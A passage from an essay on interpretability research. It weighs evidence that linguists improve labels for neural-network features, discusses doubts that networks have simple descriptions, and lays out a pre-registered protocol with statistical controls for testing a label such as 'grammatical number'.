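All these safeguards are useful only if experts are worth having, and there is little direct evidence on whether they are. The closest experiment concerns training data rather than interpretations. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers to write pairs of sentences for a test of whether one sentence follows from another. One group worked as usual. For a second group, linguists examined each batch and changed the instructions to fill gaps and remove biases. A third group could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

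The linguists made the examples more reliably difficult for the models of the time without lowering example quality. The chatroom had no measurable effect, and models trained on the linguists' data did no better on other datasets.

The result is moderately encouraging for interpretability because the linguists produced difficult test items, which are more useful than additional training data for checking a label such as "encodes grammatical number". But an item can be difficult for reasons unrelated to the label, so a difficult item isn't necessarily a good test of it.

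None of the interpretability studies described so far compared labels made with an expert's help to labels made without it, though such a comparison would be fairly simple. Researchers could take 200 features, randomly assign half to engineers working alone and half to engineers working with a linguist, and score each label by how well it predicts activations on new sentences. Both groups should spend the same number of person-hours per feature, because a second person might help just by adding time. A third group, of engineers working in pairs, would show whether a linguist contributes more than a second engineer would.

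### Are networks too complex for expert concepts?

Some AI researchers doubt that any expert could succeed at interpreting neural networks. Futrell and Mahowald quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who argued that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. On this view, a network works because it does something that no short description captures. Hendrycks and Hiscott have similar doubts about terabyte-sized models.

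Futrell and Mahowald's answer relies on Dennett's idea of a real pattern, a description that reliably predicts what a system does even if no single part of the system corresponds to it. For example, people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, but probably nothing in their heads stored that sentence before somebody mentioned it. "Belief" is still useful for predicting what they will say. Futrell and Mahowald think grammatical concepts work like this in both brains and networks. They also compare linguistic theory to Mendel's laws of inheritance, which remained useful after biologists understood DNA.

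That is a good reply to the claim that complex systems have no useful simple descriptions, but it gives less support to a claim about a particular unit. "Grammatical number" could predict all of a model's verbs even if the model had no unit, direction or circuit for it, and then every label that located number in one place would be false. An auditor who wants to monitor or remove a mechanism needs the more specific claim. Hinton's argument is also weaker than it looks, because some steps of a task can have simple descriptions even if the whole task has no simple rule. The evidence so far is mixed. A few mechanisms, such as those for number agreement, are well supported, but there are many features that nobody has managed to describe.

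### A protocol for testing a label

The safeguards fit together into a procedure, shown here for the researcher who believes that a unit encodes the grammatical number of the subject.

She starts by recruiting a linguist who favours her label and another who favours a rival, such as the number of the nearest noun. The linguists write 60 test phrases together, and each predicts which ones will activate the unit. Suppose their predictions agree on 40 phrases, such as "two sheep", and differ on 20, such as "the keys to the cabinet". Success on the 40 can't favour either label, so the 20 matter most. If the unit matches the first linguist's predictions on 17 of the 20, the probability of doing at least that well by tossing coins is 1,351/2²⁰, or about 0.0013. This assumes that the phrases are independent, so they should not all be variations on "the keys to the cabinet".

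Before anyone runs the phrases, the researcher writes down which unit she will test, at which layer and word, what level of activation counts as "active", and which results would make each linguist give up her label. She also needs to state the linking hypothesis and how likely the test is to fail even if the label is right. Choosing the unit afterwards would ruin the test, because some units may match a linguist's answers by chance. If she searched a sparse autoencoder's 8,192 features for any that agreed with the first linguist on at least 17 of the 20 phrases, she should expect to find about 11 even if every feature had only a 50% chance of agreeing on each phrase.

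Some judgements will remain, such as whether a text has become "more plural" after an intervention. The judges should not know which texts come from the intervention, which label the researcher prefers or which sentences come from a random direction. At least two people should judge each text independently, and the researcher should report their agreement, corrected for chance.

The controls depend on the claim. For an ablation, the researcher should compare the result with the effect of removing other units whose activations are equally large. For a probe or a search for a direction, she should repeat the whole analysis on an untrained copy of the network. If she used one grammatical theory to prepare the sentences, she should try another. If a label does equally well in the control condition, the test does not support it, even if the linguists find it plausible.

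Finally, another team should repeat the test in two stages. It should first reproduce the result with the original materials, and then change one thing at a time: new phrases by a different linguist, a copy of the network trained from another random start, and then a different model or language. The dispute over impossible languages shows why the stages should be separate. Ziv and colleagues changed the text, the tokens and the training settings all at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered. To make this possible, the first team must publish its phrases, code and predictions, including the predictions that failed.

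The full procedure could take two linguists several days per label, which is too slow for the millions of features a sparse autoencoder can produce. Researchers could have language models screen those features and save the full procedure for the few labels that a decision depends on, such as one an auditor will use to decide whether a model is safe to release.
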